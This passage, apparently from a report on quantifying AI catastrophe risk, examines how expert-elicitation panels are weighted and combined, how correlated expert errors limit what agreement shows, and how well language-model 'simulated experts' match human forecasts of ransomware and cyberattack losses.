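In the earlier cyberattack example, an expert gives $1 million, $10 million and $100 million as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose the expert assumes a lognormal tail, but the true tail is a Pareto with an exponent of 1. With 100 attacks in a quarter, the expert will be 95% sure that the largest attack costs less than $990 million, but it will cost more than that in 40% of quarters. If the expert answers ten independent questions of this kind, the chance that none of them reveals the mistake is only 0.6%.

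Ten quarters is a long time to wait, so the panel could instead ask about the largest loss in each of ten countries or industries. One big attack might hit several of them at once, and firms don't disclose every loss. These questions would still reveal more about an expert's estimates of extreme losses than several times as many questions about averages.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

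Testing reveals large differences between experts. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. In those studies, the best expert on a panel typically had a calibration score about 890,000 times higher than the worst. These differences don't settle whether the scores should determine how much weight each expert's estimates get.

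The most detailed evidence comes from the same 33 studies, commissioned between 2006 and March 2015 by organisations including the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke compared each panel's performance-weighted average with an equally weighted one, scoring both as they would score an expert. The performance-weighted average scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights.

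This is weak evidence, because a program had chosen each cut-off to make the weighted average do well on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that comparisons of this kind are circular in a second way, because they measure success as calibration times information, which is also the formula for the weights.

Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by setting the weights on some of the questions and testing them on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. But the weighted average's combined score was typically only 1.4 times that of the equally weighted average, compared with 3.4 times on the original questions.

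All of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting but only about 75% of its calibration score. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.5, close to the measured advantage. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, because individual experts' calibration scores differ by factors of thousands. But for someone who needs to know how bad a rare loss could be, a 95th percentile that is too low is worse than a range that is too wide, so this result supports performance weights less for tails than for ordinary estimates.

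Other tests have had different results. Robert Clemen (2008) left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others and tested them on the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they included 40.

Colson and Cooke object that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which lowers the combined chance of tails to 32% just before the forecast is tested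 on a tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%, so the test makes the weighted forecast look worse than it is.

The largest test avoided this by trying every possible split. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani (2014) applied it to 62 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 45. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of comparisons. The median result partly answers the circularity objection, because the weights don't depend on distance from the truth, but it concerns the middle of the distribution and not the tail.

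A method that does better on average can still fail on a particular panel. In San Diego, one of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every split size, and with 80% of the questions their combined score was less than half as high. Small changes to the scoring can also shift the weights. When Calleo allowed for moderate dependence between questions in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the strength of the dependence.

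Critics have also pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, one that gives experts their best expected score only if they state what they really believe. Supporters reply that the calibration score multiplied by the information score, with a cut-off, does have this property in the long run. A ten-question test is too short to count as the long run, but experts probably can't do much to exploit this when the test is unfamiliar.

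A panel on AI losses would do best to use the test mainly to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow. It could drop experts who score below a low cut-off, then publish its results with both equal and performance-based weights. The choice of weights hardly matters if the two 95th percentiles differ by 10%, but if they differ tenfold, readers need to know that the answer depends on a short test.

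### Four ways to combine five estimates

The choice of averaging formula can matter more than the choice of weights. Suppose five equally weighted experts each give a lognormal distribution for a loss. Four of them put the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and the fifth gives values 100 times higher.

| Combined by | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion | Mean |
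|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the quantiles | $10 million | $100 million | $260 million | 0.05% | $27 million |
| Geometric mean of the quantiles | $25 million | $251 million | $650 million | 0.4% | $67 million |
| Arithmetic mean of the quantiles | $208 million | $2.08 billion | $5.4 billion | 13% | $554 million |
| Linear pool | $16 million | $2.6 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $554 million |

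The median suits a panel where the outlying expert has probably made a mistake, such as entering the wrong unit. As in the earlier panel of nine, the median is not affected by how far that expert's estimate is from the others.

The geometric mean treats each expert's answer as the right number multiplied by a random error, so the errors partly cancel on a logarithmic scale. This makes sense if all five experts picture the same attack and differ only in how they quantify it. If the fifth expert is describing a different kind of attack, there is no single right number to estimate.

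Taking the arithmetic mean assumes that the experts' errors add in dollars, which is hard to justify for a quantity that spans several powers of ten. The largest answer dominates the average, even at the low end. The combined estimate gives a 5% chance of a loss below $20.8 million, while four of the five experts put that chance at 70%.

A linear pool averages probabilities instead of dollars. For each possible loss, the analyst averages the five experts' probabilities that the true loss is larger. This is equivalent to assuming that one expert's distribution is right, with a 20% chance for each. At $2.6 billion, the first four experts give practically zero and the fifth gives 25%, so the average is 5%. The pool's 95th percentile is therefore the fifth expert's 75th percentile. On a panel of nine with one such outlier, it would be the outlier's 55th percentile, and with more than twenty experts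 the outlier would no longer determine it. The ransomware simulation drew each run from one expert at random, so it produces a linear pool.

The combined estimate from a pool like this depends heavily on the weights. If the fifth expert had 9% of the weight, the combined 95th percentile would be about $850 million, and with 70% it would be $7.8 billion. In the ten-question example above, two answers were enough to move an expert from the lower weight to the higher one.

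In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler proved that the last two methods in the table always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution than a linear pool. The pool is wider because it includes the disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts are all calibrated and disagree only because they have seen different evidence, the pool is too wide, and averaging quantiles may be better. If the experts' own ranges are too narrow, the pool's extra width helps to compensate.

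Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaged quantiles did better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. But Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) report in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that averaged quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 professional panels, and at the 0.1% level in nine. They also criticize Lichtendahl and colleagues for recommending the method without checking it on real experts, but this criticism overlooks the economists. The 33 panels are still probably the better guide for AI losses, because economists regularly find out how their forecasts turned out and a panel on AI losses does not.

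The commentary attributes the poor results to the mathematics of averaging quantiles, which is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. For 0.01 and 0.99 it is 0.0198, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Bamber and his co-authors conclude that the combination tends to assign little probability wherever one expert does. This is not always true, because the densities are taken at a different loss for each expert. In the table, averaging the quantiles gives a 13% chance of a loss of more than $1 billion, although four of the five experts put that chance at 1 in 2,000.

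The linear pool is the safest default for rare AI losses because a minority view keeps its share of the probability, and the analyst can state the assumption behind that share in a sentence.

### Ice sheets and sea-level rise

Climate scientists have carried out the whole procedure for a quantity that nobody can yet observe. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The experts considered two scenarios, warming of 2°C and warming of 5°C by 2100. They met in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain.

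The experts estimated snow accumulation, surface runoff and ice discharge into the sea separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each, and also answered 16 calibration questions. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, one such question was how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Their *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* lists the scores of the remaining 20. The calibration scores ran from about 0.00000001 to 0.52, while the information scores differed by less than a factor of three, so the experts' weights depended almost entirely on calibration. Eight experts had calibration scores above 0.01, and two of them received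 58% of the weight.

The cut-off that maximised the combined score would have kept only those two. The researchers chose 0.01 instead, so that the result would represent more experts. This hardly changed the combined score, which was 0.48 with eight experts and 0.49 with two.

The combined estimate for 2100 in the 5°C scenario had a median of 51 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres. In the 2°C scenario, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. With other causes included, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise in the 5°C scenario was above two metres. The researchers concluded that planners should consider a rise of that size.

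To combine the estimates for separate processes into a total, the researchers needed to know whether extremes would occur together. They asked each expert questions of this form: if discharge from Greenland exceeds your 95th percentile, what is the chance that runoff does too? If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. For 2300 in the 5°C scenario, before adding the melting already under way, the 95th percentile of the total was 966 centimetres with the links and 823 without them. Adding the 95th percentiles for the three ice sheets, which assumes that they always reach their extremes together, would have given 1,208 centimetres.

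Wrongly treating factors as independent can cause a very large error when there are many of them. In one example, the supplement adds up ten bell-shaped variables whose extremes tend to coincide. Someone who assumed they were independent would estimate the chance of a total whose true chance is 1 in 1,000 at about 1 in 800 billion.

A ransomware panel could use the same kind of question to link the number of gangs to the damage per attack. Each expert would need to give only one more estimate, the chance that damage per attack exceeds its 95th percentile if the number of gangs exceeds its own 95th percentile.

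The choice of weights made only a modest difference to the ice-sheet results. For 2100 in the 5°C scenario, again before adding the existing melting, the eight experts' 95th percentile was 170 centimetres with performance weights and 179 with equal weights. In a version without the links between processes, equal weights for all 20 experts gave 177 centimetres, and the two best-scoring experts alone gave 130. The largest of these figures is about 40% higher than the smallest, whereas in the example with five loss estimates, the largest 95th percentile was 26 times the smallest. Ice-sheet experts share satellite records and physical models, which keep their answers within a much narrower range.

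The study still can't show that the experts it weighted most heavily are the best judges of sea level in 2100. Its calibration questions tested how well experts could state their uncertainty about measurements of ice. High sea levels would depend on instabilities in Antarctica that are much harder to check against such measurements, so an expert could do well on the calibration questions and still be wrong about the instabilities.

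### Leaving opposed views apart

Sometimes it may be better not to combine the experts' estimates. When experts disagree because they have different ideas of how something works, Granger Morgan recommends running the analysis separately with each expert's judgments to see whether the disagreement changes the conclusion (*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, 2014).

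The five loss estimates show why. Suppose the disagreement is again about backups, and only the fifth expert thinks AI will help gangs destroy them. The linear pool gives a 10% chance of a loss above $1 billion, but none of the experts believes that, since four put the chance at 0.05% and the fifth puts it at 50%. A reader who sees only the 10% wouldn't learn that the answer depends on whether AI will help gangs destroy backups, which somebody could test with an AI system and a copy of a typical firm's network.

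Supporters of combining estimates also treat such a split as a warning. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke write that when two schools of thought give ranges that don't overlap, the question may be ambiguous or there may be a deeper gap in knowledge. They add that organisers would normally go back to the experts about it.

The usual reply to Morgan is that a decision needs one number, because a regulator has to either approve a model or refuse it, even when the experts disagree. If analysts hand over five separate answers, the regulator still has to weigh them, perhaps by picking the most convenient one, and nobody else can see how. A published formula at least lets others see the weights.

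Somebody does have to weigh the views, but that doesn't mean the analyst should do it in advance. For example, the safeguard described earlier, which would halve the expected loss, would save $13 million on the first four experts' estimates and $1.3 billion on the fifth's. At a cost of $5 million, it is worthwhile on either view.

If it costs $100 million, the choice of formula decides the matter. The linear pool puts the saving at $277 million, so the regulator should require the safeguard. The geometric mean puts it at $33 million, so the regulator should not. The analyst can avoid hiding the decision in this choice by calculating how much weight the fifth expert would need for the safeguard to break even:

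weight × $1.33 billion + (1 − weight) × $13 million = $100 million

The threshold is about 7%, so the regulator only has to judge whether the chance that gangs with AI could destroy most firms' backups, as the fifth expert believes, is higher than that. It doesn't need an exact probability.

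## Does agreement among experts show that they know?

If all five experts in the last example had given the same percentiles, the choice of formula would not have mattered. A reader might also have taken their agreement as a sign that the numbers were right, and there is a good argument for doing so. Experts who know the answer will give the same number, while experts who guess can go wrong in many different ways, so a match is more likely if they know. For example, two witnesses who separately describe a blue van with a broken light have probably both seen one.

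The argument holds only if the errors are largely independent. If both witnesses read about the van in the newspaper, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the newspaper report.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong about 5 times in 100 million, and a unanimous answer is about 140,000 times more likely to be right than wrong. If a common influence gives their answers a correlation of 0.5, all 14 will be wrong about 1.5% of the time and right about 20% of the time. A unanimous answer is then only about 13 times more likely to be right than wrong, almost the same odds as if three independent advisers agreed.

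### How many opinions nine experts amount to

A similar calculation works for numerical estimates. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. For a panel of *n* experts,

variance of the average's error = variance of one expert's error × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent errors, the variance would simply be divided by *n*. The panel is therefore worth

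effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. Nine experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel at that correlation counts as more than 2. This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who call such upper bounds "remarkably low". The formula also appears in survey statistics, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work by Leslie Kish. The table includes 163 experts because that was the most who rated any single risk in the large Delphi study.

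| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 9 experts | 163 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 163 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding experts reduces the errors particular to each one. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that it leaves the error they share unchanged. Shared error also doesn't appear in the spread of the answers, because it moves them all in the same direction. If nine experts are each typically off by a factor of 10, an analyst who assumes they are independent will estimate the error of their average from how far apart their answers are, and will therefore miss the error they share.

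| Correlation of errors | Spread of the answers | Error of the average, judged from the spread | True typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 5.1 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 5.6 |
| 0.9 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 9.0 |

In this example, the panel that agrees most closely has the least accurate average.

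Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine saw the same five facts and forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. We can't simply put 0.60 into the formula, because it is a correlation between answers, and people who all follow the truth will also give similar answers.

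Nobody can calculate *r* for a catastrophe caused by AI, because measuring the experts' errors requires knowing the true answer, which nobody knows yet. Organisers could try to estimate how the experts' errors depend on one another by using test questions whose answers are known. But if the dependence can take any form, the number of questions they need grows exponentially with the number of experts, according to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022). For example, nine experts who answer yes or no can produce 512 patterns of answers. Estimating a single average correlation takes far fewer questions, but the organisers then have to assume that it also holds for catastrophes.

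### Why experts on AI share errors

Experts can share errors even if they have never met. Broomell and Budescu model each estimate as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random noise. They find that the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between those pieces of evidence. Suppose one expert judges an AI system only by its Cybench score and another only by its BountyBench score. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the estimates contain no noise, the estimates will also have a correlation of 0.8, even though the experts share no evidence. Both experts could also overlook social engineering, which neither benchmark tests.

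The nine ransomware experts had much more in common than that. They all saw the same baselines and benchmark tasks, and they had probably read many of the same papers.

Panelists also tend to come from one network. In the March 2025 study described below, one author was also on the panel, and three of the named participants later co-authored the ransomware study. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but people who work together pick up one another's assumptions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that 42% of the specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has funded much of the research on AI catastrophes.

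Similar jobs can push experts' estimates in the same direction. Someone whose funding depends on AI catastrophes being a serious problem has a reason to estimate high, and someone who sells AI has a reason to estimate low. Averaging can't remove the bias if the panel includes only one of these groups. Discussion before the experts give their final estimates can also narrow the range of those estimates without adding information, as in the Zurich experiment. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) lists earlier deliberation and a shared social background as possible causes of a common bias.

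The best forecaster may not be the best person to fill the last place on a panel. Suppose two experts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so the variance of their average is 0.9. Adding a third expert just like them would lower it to 0.87, while adding an independent expert would lower it to 0.62, even if that expert's error variance were 2. As Broomell and Budescu note, Robin Hogarth (1978) also concluded that it is better to add experts who lower the panel's average correlation than simply to add those with the best individual records.

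### Two groups that answered the same questions

An early SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), ran two small panels side by side. The experts considered a cybercrime group that uses carefully targeted emails to get into a large American company. They estimated only the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy malware once the emails had worked. The baseline without AI was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the chance if that task was the hardest one the attackers' language model could solve.

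The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop. The researchers also excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. That left seven people for the first two tasks and five for the other three.

The experts worked in two groups because in groups of more than five, some people often don't get heard. Experts from the same organisation went into different groups, and both groups had members from the public and private sectors, which should have made the groups more alike. For each task, experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer alone, five to discuss the answers within their group, and two and a half to revise them. The table shows the revised answers.

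| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 1 point |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 14 points |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 9 points |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 25 points |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 34 points |

The groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average over the five tasks. Group A thought many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought hacking contests consist of isolated puzzles, while real malware development is messy and few criminals know how to use a language model well.

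If SaferAI had run only group A, it would have reported a chance of about 72% for the hardest task, with answers only five points apart. If it had run only group B, it would have reported 38%, with no disagreement. The first figure gives an expected loss from these attacks almost twice as high as the second. The experts within each group agreed closely, even though the two groups were similar, saw the same evidence and differed by 34 points.

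The discussions may have created the two camps. On the first task, before any discussion, six of the seven experts answered between 25% and 35%. The seventh answered 75%, then changed it to 30%. On the second task, after one discussion, the initial answers ranged from 35% to 55% in group A and from 25% to 30% in group B. On the fourth task, discussion narrowed group A's range from 20 points to 5, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to consider how well the last task represented a real network and to pay less attention to how hard it was.

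However, the second task was also harder than the first, so it might have revealed differences that already existed. The study is too small to rule this out. If two of the five remaining experts had been sceptical from the start, a random split into three and two would put both in the smaller group one time in ten.

Combining the groups' answers doesn't remove the problem either. The median of the five answers for the hardest task is 70%, which is group A's view, because group A had three members and group B had two. If one member of group A had moved to group B and adopted its view, the median would have been 38%. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations* describes the same effect with three algorithms, two of them identical, where the median is always the identical pair's answer, however good the third algorithm is.

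Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's estimates could serve as a conservative lower bound, but nothing in the study rules out a lower number. Both groups also started from the same 25% baseline. If it is wrong, both could be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### Wider ranges for unusual answers

Murray and colleagues checked whether each ransomware expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlations, which they call each expert's "coherence to consensus", were between 0.08 and 0.8.

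The check assumes that everyone has the same information. An expert who has spent years on criminal forums might know that there are 1,000 gangs when the group's average is 100. This expert should give a narrow range far from the average, but would get a low score for it. Another expert could get a perfect score by giving narrow ranges near the average and wide ones further from it, even if the average was wrong by a factor of ten every time.

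The score can also be high for a purely arithmetical reason, because Murray and colleagues measured widths and distances by subtraction. Suppose an expert's ranges always run from a third of the best guess to three times it. A best guess of 100 gangs then has a range 267 wide, and a best guess of 1,000 has a range 2,667 wide. If the group's averages for those two questions were 90 and 500, the larger guess would be further from the group's average and have a wider range, even if the expert had never thought about what colleagues believed.

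### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether months of argument could bring superforecasters and specialists closer to agreement. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists made estimates, first alone and then in teams. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons. For outcomes too far in the future to score, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. This gave people a reason to learn the common opinion, whether or not it was close to the truth.

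The AI experts' final median probability of extinction from AI was 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some participants said afterwards that much of the discussion had been shallow and spread over dozens of questions, so better arguments might have had more effect. But at least one of these medians must be far from the right probability, so the two groups can't both have reached their medians by knowing the answer.

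By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
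| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But one cause, faster progress in AI than people expected, probably explains all four. If they count as a single surprise, the odds in the specialists' favour are only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

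The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists also expected more change than the superforecasters in AI, but there it made them more accurate. Despite their different backgrounds, both groups erred in the same direction on all six questions.

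Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute's report on a newer panel, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert there is also substantially underestimating progress.

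### From benchmarks to the end of the century

These forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to expect dangerous capabilities earlier than they predicted and so matters for any estimate of harm by a fixed date. But it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is once those capabilities exist, because someone could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate the harm that follows.

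The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on 38 resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Knowing who forecast best in the short term therefore gives little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse.

Waiting won't help much either. Forecasters who give extinction by 2100 a 3% or 0.38% chance give survival a 97% or 99.62% chance, so if humanity survives, the evidence will favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. Events before 2100 could show which group understands the risk better only if both groups made separate predictions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as AI systems resisting attempts to shut them down.

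### Stating ignorance separately from probability

Two experts can both put the chance of harm at 5%, one because the evidence clearly favours safety and the other because there is hardly any evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two numbers that would distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

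Lohn gives the example of a die with three sides you have seen, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four sides could have stars. If you assumed that stars appeared on the hidden sides in the same proportion as on the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3.

For a catastrophe, each expert states three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn gives one expert 0.045, 0.255 and 0.7, and another 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent evidence, multiplies every entry for one expert by every entry for the other. It counts towards catastrophe each product in which at least one expert is certain of it and the other is either certain too or ignorant:

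0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.0762

The products in which the experts contradict each other are the conflict:

0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.0261

The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

Belief = 0.0762 / (1 − 0.0261) = 0.078

The combined Belief is higher than either expert's own because the rule assumes each brought new evidence. If both had judged the same articles, Lohn would use a different formula, which gives a combined Belief of 0.052.

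Treating experts as independent when they share evidence understates their ignorance more as the panel grows. Suppose nine experts each assign 0.06 to a claim, 0.24 against it and 0.7 to ignorance. If they have judged the same evidence, the combined numbers should stay the same, with a Belief of 6%, a Plausibility of 76% and 70% ignorance. If we treat them as independent, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 7%, a Plausibility of 14% and less than 7% ignorance, even if all nine have read the same papers. The method makes ignorance visible, but someone must still judge how independent the experts are.

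Lohn also uses these numbers to look for the source of disagreements. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both could have a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics were about 50% certain that no catastrophe would happen and the worried group were only 0.15% certain of this. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe, but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The worried group was influenced by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so their Beliefs probably differ too.

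The most serious objection is that different rules for combining evidence can give very different results, some of them absurd. In a well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh, two experts disagree almost completely but both allow for the same remote possibility. Suppose one is 99% certain that a $10 billion loss would come from stolen passwords, the other is 99% certain that it would come from a dishonest employee, and each leaves 1% for a flaw in cloud software. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and assigns 100% certainty to the flaw. Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn also describes, counts the conflict as ignorance, which comes to 99.99%. Lohn acknowledges that such variation is an important shortcoming.

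Lohn also concedes that the new numbers still quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities, but replies that the aim is to communicate risk better, whether or not the estimates become more accurate. That seems a good enough reason to add two questions to a survey, but it is less help to a regulator deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price. For a $10 billion catastrophe, a Belief of 6% and a Plausibility of 76% might suggest an expected loss between $600 million and $7.6 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the regulator still has to judge which end of that range is closer to the truth.

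### Tests that separate knowledge from common opinion

Organisers usually use calibration questions to score individual experts, but the questions can also show whether experts make the same mistakes. If nine experts' medians are calibrated and their errors are independent, the truth will be above all nine medians on average once in 512 questions, and below all nine equally often. In 20 questions, the expected number of times that either happens is about 0.08. If it happens four times, the experts share errors, and the organisers should be suspicious of their agreement on the main questions.

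A panel of intelligent outsiders could show where the agreement comes from. The organisers would give them the same briefing as the experts, including the baselines and benchmark scores. If their estimates match the experts', the numbers may come from the briefing alone. In that case, the nine specialists would have added little to it, though the estimates could still be right if the briefing was good. The organisers could also recruit another panel of specialists from a different country or profession and keep the two specialist panels apart until both had finished. Agreement between those panels would be better evidence than agreement within either.

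Organisers can also ask experts to predict how their colleagues will answer. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) suggested choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If you ask Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most wrongly say yes. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. On a panel of AI experts, this method could identify a minority who know something the others don't. It can't help if nobody on the panel knows the answer.

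The best test is to measure something the experts disagree about. Models that can solve the hardest of the five tasks in the March 2025 study now exist, so researchers could give such a model to 20 teams with the skills of a typical cybercrime group and have them attack a copy of a company's network. The chance that at least 12 teams succeed is 92% if group A's estimate of 72% is right, but only 4% if group B's estimate of 38% is right.

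## Can language models stand in for missing experts?

Murray and colleagues had nine scenarios, and the ransomware experts needed weeks or months to make their estimates for one of them. For the other eight, the team used simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists would and are far cheaper. When Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the two-round panel took 11 minutes and cost $11. Its answers were close to the human ones on many questions, but that is far from enough to show that a model can estimate a rare, large loss.

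### How a simulated panel works

A simulated panel usually runs on a single model. Researchers write several descriptions of experts, known as personas, and have the model answer separately under each one. One of SaferAI's personas is a "red team operator", someone companies pay to attack their networks as a test. This operator has worked for large firms, cares about stealth and judges a method by whether it succeeds in practice. Lorenz and Fritz's five simulated experts included a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer.

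Each simulated expert gets the same briefing, which includes the baseline and a benchmark task. In SaferAI's design, described in Murray and colleagues' method paper, the model first analyses the task and infers what else an AI system could do if it could solve it. It then sets a plausible range, checks for overconfidence, considers what its number would mean in practice and gives a final estimate with reasons. The researchers use a setting that makes the model's answers vary, then take a simple average of the estimates across the expert descriptions.

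The two designs differ in how they use feedback. In Lorenz and Fritz's panels, a language model also acts as the mediator. It summarises the first-round numbers and arguments without names, and the simulated experts then revise their answers. SaferAI tried a second round but found it made little difference, so its panel of five, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered only once. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

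### How close the answers were to the human panel's

Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If a language model's three quantities were each half the human experts' and its seven probabilities were each 6% lower, its estimate of the total loss would be about one-twelfth of theirs. In the study's results, the human experts in some cases expected an increase in losses more than ten times larger than the language model's estimate.

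The close match on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because both panels saw the same baselines. If the baseline for a step is 70% and the humans raise it to 74%, a program that repeated the baseline would also be within 6% of their estimate. The simulated experts would have to outperform such a program to show that they add anything.

The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the humans did. They also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, although the AI system in the question could solve both. The humans may have avoided this only because they saw all five tasks at once and could make their answers rise with difficulty.

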